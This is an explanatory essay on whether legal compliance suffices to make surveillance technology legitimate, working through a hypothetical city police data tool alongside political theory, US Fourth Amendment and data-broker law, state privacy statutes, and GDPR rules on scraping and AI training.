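# Is Legal Compliance Enough to Make Surveillance Technology Legitimate? Privacy Law, Public Data and Affected Communities

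## What it means to ask whether legal surveillance is legitimate

Surveillance is the systematic collection or analysis of information about people. Governments once did most of it with informers and wiretaps. Much of it now draws on what people post online and on data from their phones, and companies do it too. A surveillance-based technology is any product or programme that carries out surveillance, whoever runs it. Privacy law regulates these technologies and permits many of them. Lawyers, philosophers and regulators disagree about whether legal compliance is enough to make them legitimate. Legal compliance means meeting every rule of positive law (the law actually in force) that applies to a system where it operates. Legitimacy is the moral right to operate a system or exercise a power.

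In a hypothetical city, the public safety agency licenses a software company's tool that copies residents' open social media posts and photographs. These are publicly available data, meaning personal information that anyone can lawfully access, though statutes define the term differently. The company adds phone locations from data brokers, who collect them from phone apps and advertising networks and sell them as commercially available data. Software then matches all of this to names. An officer can type in a name and see where that person slept, prayed and marched last month, or draw a box on a map and get a list of everyone who was inside it. The agency's lawyers review the contract, the privacy statutes and the constitution, and find no breach.

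Suppose the lawyers are right that the tool is legal. The example needs this assumption because most real disputes about surveillance are partly about whether somebody broke the law. One resident posts a notice for her mosque's food drive, appears in the background of a stranger's photograph of a union rally, and carries a phone whose location data places her at an addiction clinic on Tuesday afternoons. None of this information was stolen. An officer who combines it can learn things about her that no single piece reveals, which privacy scholars call aggregation. If she hears about the tool and stops going to the clinic, that is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech, worship, association or help-seeking because they may be watched. If officers run most of their searches on the streets around her mosque, the people who live there are an affected community, a group whose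 members bear a system's effects to an unusual degree, whether or not they use it or had a say in it.

### The sufficiency thesis and its weaker relatives

The sufficiency thesis is the claim that complying with the law is enough to make a surveillance system legitimate. On this view, an agency has the right to run any lawful system, without meeting any further moral condition. This is a stronger claim than that lawful systems are usually acceptable.

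This is less extreme than it may sound, because legitimacy is a modest standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes the philosopher John Rawls's view that legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice, so an institution can be unjust and still legitimate. A defender of the thesis can therefore think the city's tool is wasteful, or even unfair, and vote against the council that bought it, while holding that the agency is within its rights.

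People who say "but it's legal" often mean something weaker than that legality is enough to make surveillance legitimate. They may mean that legality is necessary, so an agency that breaks the law in running a tool has no right to run it. This is the converse of the sufficiency thesis, and it leaves open whether an agency that obeys the law has that right. Or they may mean that legality is evidence, because a practice that legislators and judges have examined and allowed is more likely to be acceptable than one they have rejected. The strength of that evidence depends on whether they did examine the practice. If a statute's drafters never imagined a market in phone location data, the fact that the statute lets a city buy the data is little evidence that the city should. Or they may mean that opponents of a lawful system have a reason to tolerate it for now and to fight it in council meetings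 and courts rather than through sabotage. Someone can accept all three claims and still think the agency has no right to run the tool.

One lawful but illegitimate system is enough to refute the sufficiency thesis, but it does not refute the other claims. A critic of the city's tool can therefore reject the sufficiency thesis without thinking that law is morally worthless. A defender who shows that law has moral value still has to show that compliance is sufficient for legitimacy.

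Under the thesis, an operator must also meet stricter standards in some places than in others. Some legal systems require proportionality: an intrusion must serve a proper aim, be necessary for it, and do no more harm than good. A disproportionate tool is unlawful there, so complying with the law includes meeting some moral standards. Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that an information flow is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. The agency is legally bound by those norms only where a legal rule has adopted them. Where the law does not address purchased data, the agency can use it and still comply with little effort.

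### Legitimacy as belief and legitimacy as right

The German sociologist Max Weber used "legitimate" to describe a belief among the ruled, and social scientists often use the word for something other than a moral right. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) argued that habit and self-interest are an unreliable basis for obedience, and that systems of authority normally also rest on a belief in their legitimacy. He classified authority by the kind of belief behind it. People may obey because of tradition, because of a leader's extraordinary personal qualities, or, under what he called legal authority, because they believe that the rules are legal and that those who hold office under them have the right to give orders.

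In this sense, a good opinion poll would largely settle whether the city's tool is legitimate. It would measure perceived legitimacy, or whether people believe the city has the right to use the tool. Bottoms and Tankebe, in *Beyond Procedural Justice*, an article on criminal justice, point to substantial evidence that legitimacy helps to secure cooperation and law-abiding behaviour, especially where officials make fair decisions and treat people fairly. But Weber observed only that many people accept power because it is legal. He did not argue that they are right to, so his account does not support the sufficiency thesis.

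The British political theorist David Beetham thought Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy was "an almost unqualified disaster". In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) objected that if legitimacy is just belief, then the powerful can manufacture it with a publicity campaign, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe must have fallen in 1989 because their public relations were poor. In his view, power is legitimate because it can be justified by people's beliefs, whether or not they have formed a belief about its legitimacy. He argues that the British electoral system, for example, lost legitimacy as its results diverged from the votes cast, before the public acknowledged any problem and without anyone changing their mind about what elections are for.

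The correction matters a great deal for surveillance because the people under it have often never heard of it. Residents who do not know about the city's tool have no opinion of it for a poll to measure. One can still ask whether the rules that allow the tool fit what residents and officers believe about policing, and that question has an answer even before any newspaper runs the story.

Beetham builds legitimacy out of three elements:

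- Power conforms to established rules. A breach produces what he calls illegitimacy.
- Beliefs shared by the powerful and the subordinate can justify those rules. Where rules and beliefs come apart, there is a legitimacy deficit.
- The subordinate express consent to the particular power relation through actions, such as voting, swearing allegiance or making an agreement. When they withdraw it, the result is delegitimation.

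He calls legal validity a first condition of legitimacy but says it is not enough, because the rules themselves need justifying. Each element comes in degrees, so a power is usually judged legitimate to some degree.

In the city, the first element holds by stipulation, but the second can still fail. Suppose officers and residents both believe that police may look at whatever a passer-by could see, but need a reason to follow someone for a month. When following someone took a car and a team of officers, a rule that let police use any information on open sale was consistent with both beliefs. Now the same rule lets an officer retrace anyone's movements over the past month out of curiosity. Neither the beliefs nor the rule has changed, but as in Beetham's electoral example, the beliefs no longer justify the rule, and this leaves a legitimacy deficit whatever the lawyers wrote.

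Consent is no easier to find. The agency bought the tool out of its software budget, and no resident did anything to express agreement to it. The resident with the Tuesday appointments did tap "accept" on a weather app, but that was an agreement with the app's maker, and Beetham requires consent to the particular power relation in question. The city's best reply is that residents voted for the council, which controls the agency. Voting does express consent and counts for something, but it is much less clear that it covers a purchase no candidate mentioned. If the council debated the tool in public, limited the searches and won an election on it, the city's case would improve on both counts, even though the tool's legal status would be the same.

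Beetham offers less protection to a watched minority than this may suggest. As a social scientist, he measured power against the beliefs current in a society and deliberately set aside independent standards of right. He also allowed that the consent of "the most significant" among the subordinate can be enough. If the city's most influential voters like the tool, the views of people who live around the mosque may count for little. Legitimacy as a moral right does not have this limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby for the point that institutions often lack legitimacy from the standpoint of oppressed minorities, who rightly see the social order as unjust. Beetham's three elements are therefore useful for identifying the questions that legal compliance leaves open, but less useful for answering them.

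### States and companies

The city agency needs a different justification from the company that sells it the tool. For a state, legitimacy is the moral right to make and enforce laws. In *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, the philosopher Peter Königs (2022) explains why a state needs such a justification. Anyone who keeps refusing to obey a government command faces escalating sanctions that end in physical force and prison. Most people would be appalled if a neighbour threatened to lock them in the basement unless they gave to charity, yet they let governments collect taxes under a similar threat. A state therefore needs a justification that the neighbour lacks. Königs argues that surveillance needs justification too, because it supports this coercion by helping the state find and punish people who disobey.

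That argument creates a problem for the sufficiency thesis. If the agency lawfully uses its tool to enforce a law that the state had no right to pass, or one whose penalties are far out of proportion to the offence, the tool is part of the wrong. Königs worries about how data is accessed and used, and about what a decaying democracy might do with equipment installed when it was healthy. He does not think that all mass collection is objectionable in itself. He imagines a perfectly benign state, where nobody ever peeks at the data and the government only enforces just laws justly, and concludes that its citizens should welcome being monitored.

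The software company cannot arrest anybody. Weber distinguished authority from the power that comes from a strong market position. A big bank, for example, may dictate terms to smaller ones without having any right to command them, although he added that such power shades gradually into authority. The company therefore needs no right to rule, but like anyone who makes money from other people, it must do so without wronging them, and the ordinary moral questions about harm, deception and fair dealing apply. The usual answer to those questions is that customers agreed and can leave. That answer works badly here because the company's customer is the city, and the people in the profiles cannot leave by closing an account.

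The two cases also meet when a company sells an agency access to its data. The agency can then use information gathered without coercion to decide whom to stop and charge, and that use carries the state's heavier burden. In his speech *Remarks on United States Signals Intelligence and Electronic Surveillance Programs*, President Barack Obama (2014) said that companies also track people and analyse their data, but that government must meet higher standards because of the state's unique power.

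### "Lawful" and "wrong" after Snowden

Obama was responding to Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) who in June 2013 gave journalists classified documents about the agency's programmes. One programme collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, including the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not their content. Obama said he had learned nothing to indicate that the intelligence community had sought to break the law. A special court oversaw the phone programme, and Congress had repeatedly reauthorised it. He nonetheless ordered an end to the programme in its existing form, conceding that it had "never been subject to vigorous public debate" and that without proper safeguards such a programme could lead to more intrusive collection. In a spring 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, 54 per cent of Americans disapproved of the government's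 collection of telephone and internet data to fight terrorism, and 42 per cent approved.

The lawfulness of a secret surveillance programme can itself be disputed, so such programmes are not clear cases of something lawful but wrong. The Canadian legal scholar Lisa Austin noticed that when they come to light, citizens protest that they must be illegal and governments answer that everything was lawful. In *Lawful Illegality*, Austin accepts that the agencies believe this in good faith, but objects that "lawful" often means lawful under the agency's own secret reading of the law. Antonio Lamer, the commissioner who reviewed Canada's signals intelligence agency, wrote in his 2005–2006 report that he had judged its activities by the Department of Justice's interpretation of the statute, although his own independent counsel disagreed with the department about key provisions.

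In the American case, the legal claim later failed in court. On 2 September 2020, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Moalin* that the phone-records programme had exceeded what Congress authorised, according to EPIC's *Appeals Court* (2020), a notice from a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case. The programme had already ended in 2015, after Congress passed a reform act, as Lawfare's *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules* recounts. Defenders of the sufficiency thesis can fairly say that, on this ruling, the thesis never covered the programme, because it requires actual compliance and the agencies had only claimed to comply. But anyone who treated "lawful" as settling the question of legitimacy in 2013 was relying on an assurance that outsiders had little means of checking.

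### Buttarelli's remark

The best-known denial of the thesis by a regulator came from Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data. In *Choose Humanity*, his speech opening the public session of a world conference of privacy commissioners in Brussels on 24 October 2018, Buttarelli (2018) said that "not everything that is legally compliant and technically feasible is morally sustainable". The remark carries weight because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's comprehensive privacy law, had begun to apply five months earlier, so he was not complaining about a lack of legislation. A month before the speech, he had told Robustelli (2018), in the interview *Buttarelli*, that problems of privacy, competition and consumer rights would remain even if everyone fully obeyed the rules.

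His argument was that laws set a minimum, and that people need ethics to draft, interpret and challenge them. He reminded his audience that slavery was once legal, and that child labour and censorship still are in many jurisdictions. ITIF's *Where Ethics Meets Data Protection* (2019), an open letter from an American technology think tank, warned against moral absolutism and asked whether he meant to equate online data collection with slavery. That may be a fair complaint about tone, but his argument does not depend on the comparison. Slavery shows that some practices are illegitimate even when they are legal, but not that a particular surveillance system in a modern democracy is illegitimate. Someone could still hold that legal compliance is enough for legitimacy in democracies with working courts.

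Buttarelli also reported more practical objections. Some distinguished privacy experts thought the GDPR's rules on lawfulness, consent and accountability were enough, and wanted to avoid the uncertainties of ethics. Some regulators feared that talk of ethics would weaken the new law from inside, and some companies hoped it would, since a vague duty is easier to meet than a precise one. That danger is real, and it is a reason not to substitute ethics for rules. Buttarelli wanted ethics in addition to rules, partly because he thought the GDPR, which protects the rights of individuals, had less to offer the more data processing affected a collective interest. In a European version of the invented city, each worshipper at the mosque could ask for her own file, but there would be no file for the congregation to request, even though the tool has mapped its Friday attendance.

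## How privacy law permits the use of posted and purchased data

Two items in the resident's file show how the city's lawyers could find no breach. One is her public post about the mosque's food drive, and the other is a record that her phone was at the addiction clinic on a Tuesday afternoon, which her weather app collected and a data broker sold. In the United States, the agency can obtain both without anyone clearly breaking the law, though the legality of obtaining the phone record depends on a constitutional question that the Supreme Court has not answered. In the European Union, the law still protects the post after she publishes it, and a broker would struggle to sell the phone record lawfully.

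### An open post in American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police normally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge may issue one only if there is a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. But the Amendment applies only if what the police do counts as a "search". Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, the Supreme Court has treated police conduct as a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In the same case, the Court excluded whatever a person "knowingly exposes to the public". An officer who reads the food-drive notice online is therefore not conducting a search, just as he would not be if he read it on a lamp post.

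The software company copied the notice along with millions of others. The federal computer crime statute punishes access to a computer "without authorization", but in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court concluded that copying profiles anyone can open probably does not violate it. A platform can still sue a scraper for breaching its terms of use, and LinkedIn later won on that ground. That claim belongs to the platform, so the woman who wrote the notice has no contract claim if the platform licenses its posts to the software company instead.

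### Phone records and the third-party doctrine

The resident shared the phone record only with an app, not with the public. In the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan traced the older rule for such records to two cases from the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had given them to the bank and taken the risk that it would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this rule to the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. Under the resulting third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a business generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for it. Applied strictly, the doctrine would leave the resident's phone record unprotected as soon as the app received it.

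The Court first refused to apply the doctrine to location data in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Detectives investigating a string of shop robberies had made wireless carriers hand over records of the cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. Five justices held that this was a search. They reasoned that such records are far more revealing than a list of dialled numbers, because people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices. They also reasoned that people do not "share" the records in the usual sense, because a phone generates them automatically and modern life is hardly possible without one. The Court did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, and decided only that obtaining seven days of records was enough to count as a search.

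*Chatrie* arose from a robbery in May 2019, when a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which compels a company to disclose which phones were near a place at a given time. The warrant covered a 150-metre radius around the building. Google first supplied anonymised records for 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The records came from Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

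The government argued that two hours of movements reveal too little for the Fourth Amendment to apply. The Supreme Court disagreed on 29 June 2026. Kagan wrote that even a single trip can be private, and that the Amendment's protection has never depended on how much the police learn. Her examples, taken from an earlier opinion, included trips to a psychiatrist and an abortion clinic, and the resident's Tuesday appointment is the same kind of visit.

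The government also argued that Chatrie chose to share his movements, because Location History was optional and only about a third of Google account holders used it. The majority replied that Google had prompted people repeatedly, often warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service, and had not told them in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some opt-in, so if every opt-in cancelled constitutional protection, emails and photographs stored with a technology company would lose it too.

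The Court voted 6–3 and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have relied on property law, reasoning that Chatrie owned his Location History because he could edit, export and delete it. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito asked the majority a hard question: what principle now separates location data from bank records, which can also show that someone donates to a mosque or pays a psychiatrist? *Miller* remains good law, so the police may still get records of the resident's card payments to the clinic without a warrant, though they would need one to compel Google to disclose her visits.

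### Why buying the same record is an open question

In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police forced a company to hand over data, whereas the city agency bought its data. In *Surveillance for Sale*, written after *Chatrie*, Resch found no court that had directly decided whether buying commercial location data is a search.

Resch describes two ways a phone's location can reach a data broker. A broker may pay an app's developer to include a software development kit, a small block of code that reports the phone's location. Or the location may be shared through real-time bidding, the automated auction that fills an advertising slot in milliseconds. The request for bids can send the phone's advertising ID and coordinates to many potential buyers, who can keep them even if they lose the auction. Other companies then combine data from these sources and sell access to it. Gravy Analytics did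 this for commercial customers, while its subsidiary Venntel became a main supplier to federal agencies.

The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 places few limits on this trade. It restricts what telephone and internet providers may give the government without legal process, but it does not stop them from giving private parties customer records other than the contents of messages. It also does not cover a typical data broker, because the broker does not offer a communications service to the public.

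The case for allowing the government to buy data begins with the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the government but not private sellers. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a plain-clothes officer bought magazines in a shop, and the Supreme Court found neither a search nor a seizure because the clerk had willingly sold what was on display. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021) that the Constitution ordinarily lets the government buy business records too. It would also be odd to bar only the police from seeing data that any advertiser can buy.

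Resch reports that Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, prefers a different comparison. Suppose the police want to search a flat without a warrant and pay the landlord a hundred dollars for the spare key. The landlord's willingness does not entitle them to search, because the privacy at stake is the tenant's. The dispute is largely about whether the clinic record is more like the shop's stock or the tenant's home.

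*Chatrie* gives some support to each side. The majority stressed that users reasonably regard Location History as their own, as they do their photographs, partly because Google's users could view and edit their timelines. People don't edit their files at Venntel, so Gorsuch's property theory would also be harder to apply there. On the other hand, the resident has shared even less with a broker she has never heard of than Chatrie shared with Google. The opinion's wording also leaves room for both rules, because a purchase gives the government access without a demand. Kagan wrote at one point that the police intrude when they "demand" location records, and at another that a search occurs when the government "accesses" them.

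*Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, points out that the ruling also leaves open when a person has "truly shared" her location and what consent would be enough. A broker could argue that a plainly worded prompt mentioning sale to the police is enough. Resch thinks *Chatrie* has made warrantless buying harder to defend. That seems right, because if compelling the disclosure of two hours of data is a search, it is awkward to say that buying a year of data is not. Still, the city's lawyers could truthfully advise after *Chatrie* that the Supreme Court had not forbidden the purchase.

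### The FBI's purchases and the bills in Congress

On 18 March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the bureau buys commercially available data in ways consistent with federal privacy law and had obtained "valuable intelligence" from it, according to The Washington Times (2026). In 2023 his predecessor, Christopher Wray, had said that the bureau once used commercial location data in a national security pilot but had no further plans to do so, according to Lawfare. The Washington Times presented the two statements as contradictory. Both may have been true when made, in which case the bureau resumed buying data without needing anyone's permission.

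Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked Patel to promise to stop buying Americans' location data. Patel would not, and Wyden called the practice "an outrageous end run around the Fourth Amendment", TechSpot reported. The committee's Republican chair, Tom Cotton, defended it, saying that other people can buy the same data.

Sen. Ron Wyden's proposed remedy is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), whose contents page lists a ban on federal law enforcement buying personal data from brokers. The bill would also extend Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act for four years and, according to a summary from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, require a warrant for access to Americans' data gathered under it, except in emergencies. Wyden's and Lofgren's offices both describe the data-broker ban as a limit on federal purchases, so it might not affect the city agency.

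Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans. The FBI can then search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant. Section 702 does not concern purchases, but reformers have tied the two issues together because both involve warrantless access to Americans' data, and because Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it. The intelligence agencies badly want it renewed, which makes the renewal bill a good place to add purchase restrictions they do not want.

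That leverage has kept both issues unsettled. On 11 June 2026 the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198 (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the authority lapsed the next day. Collection continued under annual certifications that a special court had approved in March, and existing orders allow it to run until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Roll Call before the lapse that no court had tested whether a certification remains valid after the statute lapses.

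After the November elections, supporters of Section 702 proposed reviving it by attaching it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits. Himes said the hurry was because next year's Congress would pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). On 12 November, a campaign group and 26 others wrote to ask congressional leaders not to use the defence bill this way and Congress to close the data-broker loophole (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). By 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

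A narrower limit advanced separately on 13 May 2026, when the House Appropriations Committee added a data-broker amendment to a major funding bill, according to Demand Progress' *House Committee Advances Privacy Protections Against Data Brokers* (2026). The amendment would stop the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US Marshals and the federal firearms bureau from spending public money on the personal data of people living or travelling in the country, according to *Espaillat, Lofgren, and Wyden Lead Congressional Efforts to Close Data Broker Loophole* (2026), from Rep. Adriano Espaillat's office. The committee vote does not make the amendment law, and the Senate did not pass a similar bill that the House approved in 2024.

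### State privacy statutes and the "publicly available" exemption

Many American states have general privacy statutes that let people see, correct and delete the data companies hold on them, and opt out of its sale. The food-drive notice falls outside most of them. California's Consumer Privacy Act does not count as personal any information that a business has "a reasonable basis to believe is lawfully made available to the general public" by the consumer or by widely distributed media. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act has a very similar exemption, which also covers information made public by someone the consumer told, "unless the consumer has restricted the information to a specific audience".

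Both statutes apply a test of what the business could reasonably believe about access, regardless of what the resident expected to happen to her notice. She has no statutory right to make the software company delete its copy because she wanted hungry strangers to find the notice, though she would have kept her rights over it if she had limited it to friends. In California, biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge is not "publicly available", so a face template extracted from the rally photograph can still count as personal information even if the photograph does not.

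A serious argument for the exemption is that, without it, a newspaper archive or a search engine might have to delete true statements whenever their subjects asked. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and disseminating information as speech, so a state that tried to control the reuse of public facts would invite a First Amendment challenge. Legislators made the exemption broad partly to avoid such challenges.

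The legal idea of "publicly available" information is broad, with consequences that a person posting a notice is unlikely to foresee. Rachel Hong, Jevan Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions scraped from the web for training AI models. They examined about 0.1 per cent of it and found identity documents, credit cards and hundreds of CVs and cover letters. The collection's curators had used software to blur faces, but the researchers estimated from their sample that it had missed around 100 million across the whole collection. They argue for narrowing the definition of "publicly available" so that it no longer protects indiscriminate scraping.

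The audit is good evidence that people cannot easily tell what they have exposed, or to whom. Somebody who uploads a CV for one employer may not know that a crawler can reach it. The audit is weaker evidence against applying the exemption to the food-drive notice, which its author deliberately published to everyone. A narrower exemption could protect the CV by applying only when the person meant to address the public. Colorado's statute partly does this by exempting only what a company reasonably believes the consumer herself made public.

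The clinic record is not publicly available under any of these definitions. Many state statutes treat precise location as sensitive and require consent before a company uses it. The resident's tap on the weather app's prompt may count as consent. California instead lets residents tell a business to limit its use of the data. A few states, including Maryland and Oregon, have banned companies from selling precise location data. But these statutes generally bind businesses and exempt public bodies, so they can stop the city's supplier from selling the data without restricting the city. In 2025 Montana became the first state to bar government agencies from buying such data when they would otherwise need a warrant or similar legal process to get it.

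### European law and the legitimate-interests test

The GDPR has no general exemption for public information. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so in a European version of the city the software company would need a legal basis for copying the food-drive notice. The regulation lists six. Consent is one, but a scraper has no practical way to ask millions of strangers, and the usual choice is "legitimate interests". The EU's Court of Justice requires a company relying on that basis to satisfy three conditions:

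- The company, or a third party, pursues a legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful and real. In October 2024 the court confirmed, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, that a commercial interest can qualify.
- The processing is necessary for that interest. If the company could do the job about as well with less data or less intrusion, it fails here.
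- The rights and interests of the people concerned do not override the company's. Regulators look at how sensitive the data is, what could happen to people, which safeguards the company offers and what people could reasonably expect when they posted.

The company might fail the first condition. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a business like Meta cannot claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to share with the police, because preventing crime is unrelated to its commercial activity. The company in the example could answer that supplying the police *is* its commercial activity. Even if a court accepted that, the third condition would be hard to meet, since few people who advertise a food drive expect their post to end up in a police search tool. The police could not rely on legitimate interests at all. A separate EU directive requires them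 to have a legal basis, and national courts can review their intrusions for proportionality under human rights law.

The resident's notice raises a further problem because it suggests her religion. The GDPR generally forbids processing data that reveals religious belief, health, political opinions and several other sensitive matters, and in 2022 the Court of Justice held that the ban also covers data that reveals them only by inference. One exception covers data "manifestly made public by the data subject". In the 2023 Meta case the court read this exception strictly, requiring that the person clearly chose, for instance through her account settings, to open the information to an unlimited number of people. The notice probably qualifies, but the company must still satisfy the three conditions above. The stranger's photograph of her at the union rally does not qualify, because she did not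 publish it.

She also did not make her visit to the clinic public. The location record reveals something about her health, so selling it would normally require her explicit consent to that particular use, and a general "accept" button would not be enough. But this requirement is not always enforced. In 2024 journalists at netzpolitik.org and Bayerischer Rundfunk, two German news organisations, obtained 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany as a free sample from an American data broker.

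Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of face images from the internet or CCTV, the method that made the American company Clearview AI notorious. Neither consent nor a balancing test can exempt such a system. The ban is narrow, however. It does not cover tools that collect only text and locations, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude, for example, scraping faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people.

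### Meta's training on public posts

The largest European test of these rules began in 2024, when Meta announced a plan to train its AI models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, so users would have to object instead of being asked to agree. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead regulator in the EU, asked Meta to delay the plan, and Meta paused it.

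In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on AI models at Ireland's request. It accepted that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for training on personal data, including scraped data, if the developer satisfies all three conditions. It also warned that people do not necessarily expect their data to be used in a particular way just because it is public. It said regulators should consider the privacy settings available, the nature of the source and whether people know that the information is online.

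In April 2025, Meta announced that it would resume its plan to train AI on users' public posts. It notified users and gave them an objection form. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia sought an injunction, which the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May 2025. The judges accepted that developing an AI model is a legitimate interest and were not persuaded that less intrusive means, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would have served it equally well. In balancing the interests, they gave weight to the fact that Meta used only public posts, removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses from the training data, and let users object or make their posts private. Meta began training four days later.

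The weakest part of the ruling concerns sensitive facts that users had posted about other people. Those people had not made the facts public themselves, so the exception could not apply to them. The court held that in this setting the prohibition takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal. The GDPR's text contains no such condition, although the Court of Justice has taken a comparable approach to search engines. The Cologne decision was also interim, reached under time pressure and without a reference to the Court of Justice, so Meta's position is less secure than it would be under a final judgment.

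If a European resident did not object, her food-drive notice may therefore have helped to train a language model, with a German court's provisional approval. The same reasoning would not easily apply to the city's tool, because Meta's safeguards made it harder to connect a post to its author, while the tool is meant to let an officer search for her by name.

National regulators have differed over scraping. In May 2024 the Dutch authority advised that scraping by private organisations is almost always illegal, partly because it believed a purely commercial interest cannot be legitimate. The Court of Justice rejected that view five months later. The French authority took a more permissive position in its June 2025 guidance. It allows scraping for AI development on the basis of legitimate interests, but expects developers to decide in advance what data they need, delete irrelevant data and exclude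 sites that use technical means to signal their opposition to scraping.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would settle some of this. It would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to the balancing test and an unconditional right to object. It would also add an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out, and narrow the definition of personal data. In February 2026 the European regulators urged legislators not to adopt the new definition. The amendments will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt them. Adoption would make Meta's legal position safer, but companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose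 posts they use.

### Consent and its critics

In both legal systems, consent can authorise a use of data that would otherwise be unlawful. American law relies mostly on notice and choice, in which a company publishes a privacy policy and the law treats people who keep using the service as having agreed. The GDPR is stricter, requiring consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and silence does not count as consent. The weather app's prompt might satisfy an American statute but fail the European standard, because a user cannot give specific consent to a forecast, an advertising auction and a sale to the police with one tap.

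In *Murky Consent* (2024), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that both versions of consent fail and that privacy consent is fictitious most of the time. Under notice and choice, there is usually no evidence that anyone agreed. Asking for express consent produces better evidence, but companies can pressure or manipulate people into giving it, and nobody can give thoughtful answers to thousands of organisations. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American who read the privacy policy of every website she visited would need about 200 hours a year. Even if she read the weather app's policy, she could not learn what software will one day infer from her data, because the app's developer does not know either.

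The majority in *Chatrie* similarly declined to treat a tap on Google's prompt as a decision to reveal every movement. Alito replied that most Google accountholders managed without the location service, and that Google did tell its users it might share their information with the police. His argument is partly persuasive, because people do refuse when the question is short and refusing is easy, as many iPhone owners did once Apple made apps ask before tracking them. Consent to one clear request from one company can be real, but it is much harder to find when a weather app collects the data and a series of companies then resell it.

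Solove would keep consent, because without it regulators might decide what everyone may do with their own information. He proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", let it authorise only limited uses, and require companies not to betray people's expectations or expose them to unreasonable risk. Under that approach, the resident's tap would let the app use her location to forecast rain, but would not by itself make it lawful to sell the record of her clinic visit.

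## How separate pieces of public data combine into an intrusive profile

The city's lawyers checked the food-drive notice and the clinic record separately, because American privacy law focuses mostly on how an agency obtained each item. An officer reads them together, but only after somebody has collected the data, linked the pieces to one person and inferred further facts about her. Somebody may then act on the result, and each of these steps can cause a harm that the previous one did not.

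### From collection to action

When the software company copies the notice, the stranger's photograph of the union rally and millions of other items, it learns almost nothing about the resident. The photograph shows an unnamed face in a crowd. The location file lists coordinates under an advertising ID, a string of characters with no name beside it. She does lose control over the copies at this step. She can delete the notice next week, but the company will still have it, and so will anyone who breaks into its servers.

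Linking connects the items to one person. The face in the crowd matches her profile picture, and the phone behind the advertising ID spends every night at her address. Before the items are linked, her neighbours could know that she organised a food drive, and a data broker could know that some phone visited the clinic on Tuesdays, but neither could tell that both facts were about the same woman. Linking removes that protection, and it is also the first step that can attach information to the wrong person. A bad match would put the rally in the file of someone who never went.

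An officer can infer things about a person that none of the items contains. He may conclude from her Tuesday visits to the clinic that she is in treatment for addiction. If he is right, the agency knows something she may have told nobody outside the clinic. But she may work at the reception desk or drive her brother there, in which case the agency has a false belief about her that she cannot correct because she does not know about it.

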